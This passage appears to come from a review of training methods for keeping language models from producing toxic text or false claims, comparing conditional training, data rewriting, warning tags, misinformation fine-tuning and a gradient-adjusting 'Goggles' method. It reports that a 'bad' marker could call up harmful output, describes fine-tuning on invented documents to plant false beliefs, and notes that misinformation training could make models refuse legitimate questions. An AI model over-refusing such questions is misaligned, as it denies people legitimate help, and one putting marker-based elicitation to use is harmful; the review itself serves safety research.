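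The tests covered the models' output and general abilities, not whether they could recognise toxic text. In principle, though, conditional training gives a model the probabilities it needs to recognise bad text. Suppose the model gives the brain myth a probability of 0.02 after the "bad" marker and 0.001 after the "good" one. If both markers are equally common, Bayes' rule gives a 95 per cent chance that the sentence belongs with the bad text (0.02 ÷ 0.021).

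Wang and colleagues object that conditional training still teaches the model to produce the bad text, so anyone who can insert the "bad" marker could call it up. That would be dangerous for instructions for making weapons, but it could be useful for a common misconception, because a developer could insert the marker when a user wants a simulated pupil or a character who believes the myth.

Another possibility is to leave the bad text in, unlabelled, and suppress the output later. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, pretrained OLMo-1B on clean web text mixed with posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum, which made up as much as a quarter of the data. The model detected toxicity better when it was trained on more of these posts. Its output was more toxic at first, but the toxicity was easier to remove afterwards. The table gives toxicity scores out of 100 on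 one set of prompts.

| Later treatment | Clean data only | 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Preference training (DPO) | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering of hidden states | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering of hidden states | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Strong steering raised the 4chan model's loss on ordinary text from 2.62 to 3.23, so it probably damaged other abilities as well as reducing toxicity.

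Li and colleagues offer an explanation based on a tiny network that had to fit 12 patterns into four dimensions. When one pattern was rare in the training data, the network stored it in a direction that overlapped heavily with another pattern's. More examples reduced the overlap. Training a language model on more toxic text may likewise give toxicity a more distinct direction, which would be easier to suppress without disturbing anything else. If the same is true of misconceptions, a model trained on plenty of text about the brain myth might be easier to correct without damaging its ability to discuss the myth. But the experiment varied how often a pattern appeared and didn't involve a claim that appears in both assertions and rebuttals.

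Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, rewrote the bad text instead. They scored web pages for harm and had a language model turn the milder ones into educational material. For example, a page showing a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what happened and why it was wrong. They also turned the worst pages into refusals and moral lessons. They pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different mixtures, gave them all safety training, fine-tuned them on maths, and then measured how often they complied with harmful requests:

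| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Safest text and rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral lessons | 20.0% |

Training only on the safest text made the model less safe, perhaps because it had no examples of harmful requests to learn from. Rewriting the pages helped, but the test measured compliance, not understanding.

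Maini and colleagues also inserted a warning tag at random points in harmful text. When the finished model writes, software checks how likely the tag is to follow each possible continuation and discards the half where it is most likely. Together with the rewritten data, tagging lowered the success rate to about 8 per cent. Tagging only during later fine-tuning left it at about 30 per cent. If the tag marked misconceptions instead, it might also become likely partway through a rebuttal, because a rebuttal repeats the myth's words, and the software could then discard the rebuttal.

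### One myth under each design

The table shows how these designs apply to the two sentences from earlier, assuming the classifier labels only the first as bad: "People use only ten per cent of their brains. Scientists call this a myth."

| Design | What the model sees | Tokens that carry loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Both sentences | All of them |
| Filtering | Nothing, because the page is gone | None |
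| Removal | Blanks, then "Scientists call this a myth." | The second sentence |
| Masked SLUNG | Both sentences | The second sentence |
| Unlikelihood SLUNG | Both sentences | All of them, but the first sentence carries a penalty |
| Conditional training | "Bad" marker, first sentence, "good" marker, second sentence | All of them, including the markers |
| Raw text, corrected later | Both sentences | All of them at first; later training discourages the myth |
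| Rewriting | "The popular idea that people use only ten per cent of their brains is false." | All of them |
| Tagging | Both sentences, with warning tags inserted in the first | All of them, including the tags |

Among the designs that discourage the assertion, rewriting gives the model the most direct practice at discussing the myth, because it rewards the model for stating the myth inside a denial. But that reward could spread from rebuttals to assertions, just as a penalty can spread from assertions to reports. Masked SLUNG avoids that risk with this document but gives the model no practice at stating the myth. A mixture might therefore work better than either alone, since the model could learn to recognise the myth from masked assertions while practising how to write about it on ordinary rebuttals.

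Comparing removal with masked SLUNG shows the importance of keeping the first sentence visible. Both methods train on the same tokens, but under removal the model sees "Scientists call this a myth" without any way to learn what "this" refers to.

### Tests on false claims

No published study seems to have tested SLUNG on false claims or on a much larger model. Two other projects have trained models on false claims while trying to stop them from asserting those claims.

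Raza, Qureshi and colleagues (2025), in *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models*, fine-tuned four models on 1,611 fact-checked false claims, each paired with a correction. They mixed these pairs with about 30,600 ordinary questions and true answers. For the brain myth, a training example might contain the claim, a label marking it false, and the correction "People use virtually all of their brains", and training would reward the model for giving the correction.

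On average, the models rejected 76.0 per cent of 200 new false claims, up from 45.8 per cent, while their MMLU scores fell by only half a point. When trained on health claims alone, they rejected 84 per cent of other false health claims, 69 per cent of those about science and 62 per cent of those about politics. So the models learned more than a list of myths, though what they learned transferred imperfectly to other subjects.

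These rejection rates cover only false claims, so a model that rejected every claim would score 100 per cent. Raza and colleagues acknowledge that this training could make models refuse legitimate questions that resemble misinformation, and leave that problem for later work. They also list phrases such as "some people say" among the signs of misinformation that models should learn to reject. This could lead models to reject honest reports of what people believe, which often begin the same way.

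Penman (2026) found in *Epistemic Goggles* that stating in a training document that a claim is false does little to make the model treat it as false. In one experiment, after fine-tuning on thousands of invented documents about the singer Ed Sheeran winning the 100-metre sprint at the 2024 Olympics, Qwen3-8B treated the story as false in only 22 per cent of its answers. Adding strongly worded warnings before and after each document did not change that figure. Across all the experiments, models trained on documents with such warnings identified the claims as fictional about 9 per cent of the time.

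The training loss may explain this. A warning is short, but the document that follows contains many tokens asserting the claim, and training rewards the model for predicting each one. The model can learn to predict those tokens well without applying the warning to a later question that doesn't include it. Conditional training partly avoids this problem because it labels each sentence and supplies the "good" marker when the model is in use.

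Penman's solution is to change the weight updates while leaving the loss alone. It works in three stages:

1. A copy of the model is the teacher. It sees a false document, an instruction to treat the content as fictional, and a question, and writes an answer that says the content is made up.
2. Another copy, the student, trains on the document without any warning. A small added network, called Goggles, adjusts each gradient before it changes the student's weights. Training adjusts Goggles until the student's answers resemble the teacher's.
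3. The researcher freezes Goggles and uses it while training a fresh copy of the model on new documents.

Models trained this way identified the false content as fictional about 91 per cent of the time, even though the documents presented it as true. They could still describe the content. Their scores on TruthfulQA and a science test didn't fall, and their knowledge of real facts related to the invented subjects hardly changed.

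A second version taught the model that the documents were planted test material from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The model named this source in 79 per cent of its answers rejecting claims about an invented dentist, but in only 10 per cent of those rejecting the Sheeran story. It never mentioned the source when answering neutral questions. This comes closer to discussing a false claim than most of the toxicity results do, because the model had learned where the claim came from and mentioned this mainly when asked whether the claim was real.

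Training Goggles took about 12 hours on 16 powerful processors and has to be repeated for each model and each kind of message. For a short list of myths, it is easier to train the model on the false documents and the teacher's answers at the same time, which worked at least as well in the two cases Penman tried. This method requires new questions and answers for every subject, which is manageable for the brain myth but not for everything on the internet.

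The method kept the model from adopting false claims that were new to it, but these experiments didn't test whether it could remove a false belief the model already held. Goggles also stopped working when the learning rate, which controls the size of each weight update, was lower than the one used to train it. Penman graded whether answers treated a claim as false, but didn't ask the models to explain why anyone would believe it.
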